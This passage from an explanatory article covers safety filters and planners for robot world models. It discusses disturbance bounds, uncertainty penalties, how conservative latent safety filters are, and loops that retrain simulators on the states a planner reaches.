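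They also tested the filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. However, it can adapt to an error only after observing it. Cao and Bansal also warn that a large radius can include latent states that are not physically meaningful. The filter would then block a safe action because of a state that could not occur, much as a search can report a spurious failure, so they cap the radius.

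### Disturbances that push the system out

A gust of wind can take a drone out of A even when the plan stays inside. Seo and colleagues assume no unknown disturbances. If engineers can put an upper limit on the disturbance, they can add that limit to the one-step error. Suppose a gust can move the drone by up to 2 cm per step, on top of the simulator's 1 cm error. With L = 1.1, the error bound then stays below 30 cm for 7 steps instead of 14.

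Frequent replanning helps because each new plan starts from a measured state, which resets the accumulated error to the measurement error. The planner still needs an allowed action in whatever state it is in after the gust. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty limit and also trains the filter against harmful but plausible changes to the predicted next state.

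A disturbance larger than the allowance can push the system into an untested state. UNISafe handled this poorly in a simulated task where Cao and Bansal altered the model's time step or delayed its images. It had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but it often classified the current state as unfamiliar and kept calling the fallback policy until the arm stalled. The fallback policy came from the same world model and could not return the arm to familiar states. The backup used outside A should therefore not depend on the simulator. For some robots, a separately tested emergency stop would be enough.

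### Useful actions that a limit forbids

Normal driving data contain few emergency swerves, so a planner confined to familiar actions might brake gently and hit an obstacle it could have swerved around. Experiments confirm that unfamiliar actions can be valuable. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running and changed the reward so that it had to jump. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new reward, and methods that keep the policy close to the recorded one averaged at most 1,070. MOPO averaged 4,017 with its uncertainty penalty and 2,971 without it, and the results without it varied far more. A moderate penalty therefore worked better than either removing the penalty or keeping the policy close to the recorded one.

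A penalty also lets the planner weigh an untested plan against bad familiar ones. Suppose every familiar plan ends in a collision that costs 100, while an untested swerve has a predicted cost of 10. An uncertainty penalty of 50 raises the swerve's cost to 60, so the planner swerves. A penalty of 95 raises it to 105, so the planner accepts the collision. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policy worse.

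A filter refuses some safe actions because they look the same as unsafe ones in the latent space, so it has to treat them alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. They define overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. They prove that a filter which makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe action. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must refuse those 200.

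They compared three designs on a visual navigation task, with the same limit on the chance of accepting an unsafe action. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. The proven minimum does not strictly apply to these filters, because they can distinguish actions within a cell. Still, the ranking suggests that engineers can avoid some refusals without raising the chance of accepting an unsafe action.

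Reducing the remaining refusals requires a wider A. *SAFER* (2026) argues that keeping a driving planner where its model is reliable gives up improvements beyond the data. Its method stages failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and refits the model on states the planner reaches. To allow emergency swerves, engineers could run them in the reference solver, retrain the simulator on the results, and repeat the adversarial search with swerves included before relaxing the planner's limit.

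### Retraining on the states that the planner reaches

Engineers can also use the planner to find which states to test. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the following loop.

1. Use the current simulator to compute a policy.
2. Run the policy in the real system and record what happens. A reference solver can take the real system's place.
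3. Add about as many recordings from a fixed exploratory source, such as a human expert.
4. Retrain the simulator on everything collected so far, and repeat.

They also explain why a single batch of data is not enough. Their bound on the policy's performance multiplies the simulator's average error by a mismatch factor, which depends on how much more often the policy visits some states than they appear in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a region that supplied 0.1% of the data, this factor is at least 100. Large mismatches are likely because a simulator can make rarely sampled states seem better than they are, and the planner then favors those states. The loop removes the new policy's mismatch from the bound. The bound still includes a second factor, which depends on how well the exploratory data cover the states that a good policy would visit.

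The loop should settle if a single model in the chosen class is accurate on all the pooled data, the planner finds nearly optimal policies for each simulator, and the exploratory data cover the behavior of a good policy. Each round tests the simulator on states its own planner has just chosen. With a suitable training method, the average error in these tests approaches that of the best single model. If that error is low, the simulators are accurate on average on the states their planners choose, although the error in a single late round can still be high.

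If no model in the class fits all the data, correcting the model in one region may make it less accurate in another, and the planner can move between them indefinitely. For a simulator with 20 exploitable regions, the loop finishes after 20 rounds if each round corrects one region and creates none, but it never finishes if every correction creates another. Retraining created new false minima in the molecular potentials. The guarantee also does not cover an opponent who adapts to each correction, as in Go.

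Engineers can check whether the loop has settled by measuring the simulator's error on each round's new states before retraining on them. If 300 independent tasks produce no serious error, engineers can be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of such tasks with the current planner.

Recent work on world models uses similar loops. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes collecting a planner's failed trajectories, fine-tuning the world model on them and retraining the planner. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also describes continuing training on existing recordings, with more weight on the actions the planner prefers. If the recordings contain few such actions, engineers still have to carry out those actions.

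*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* calls its method's need for a trusted simulator a major drawback in realistic settings. Without one, the real robot has to carry out the early plans, including those that exploit the model's errors. Engineers could keep the planner close to the tested states at first and relax this limit as the model's error on newly reached states falls.
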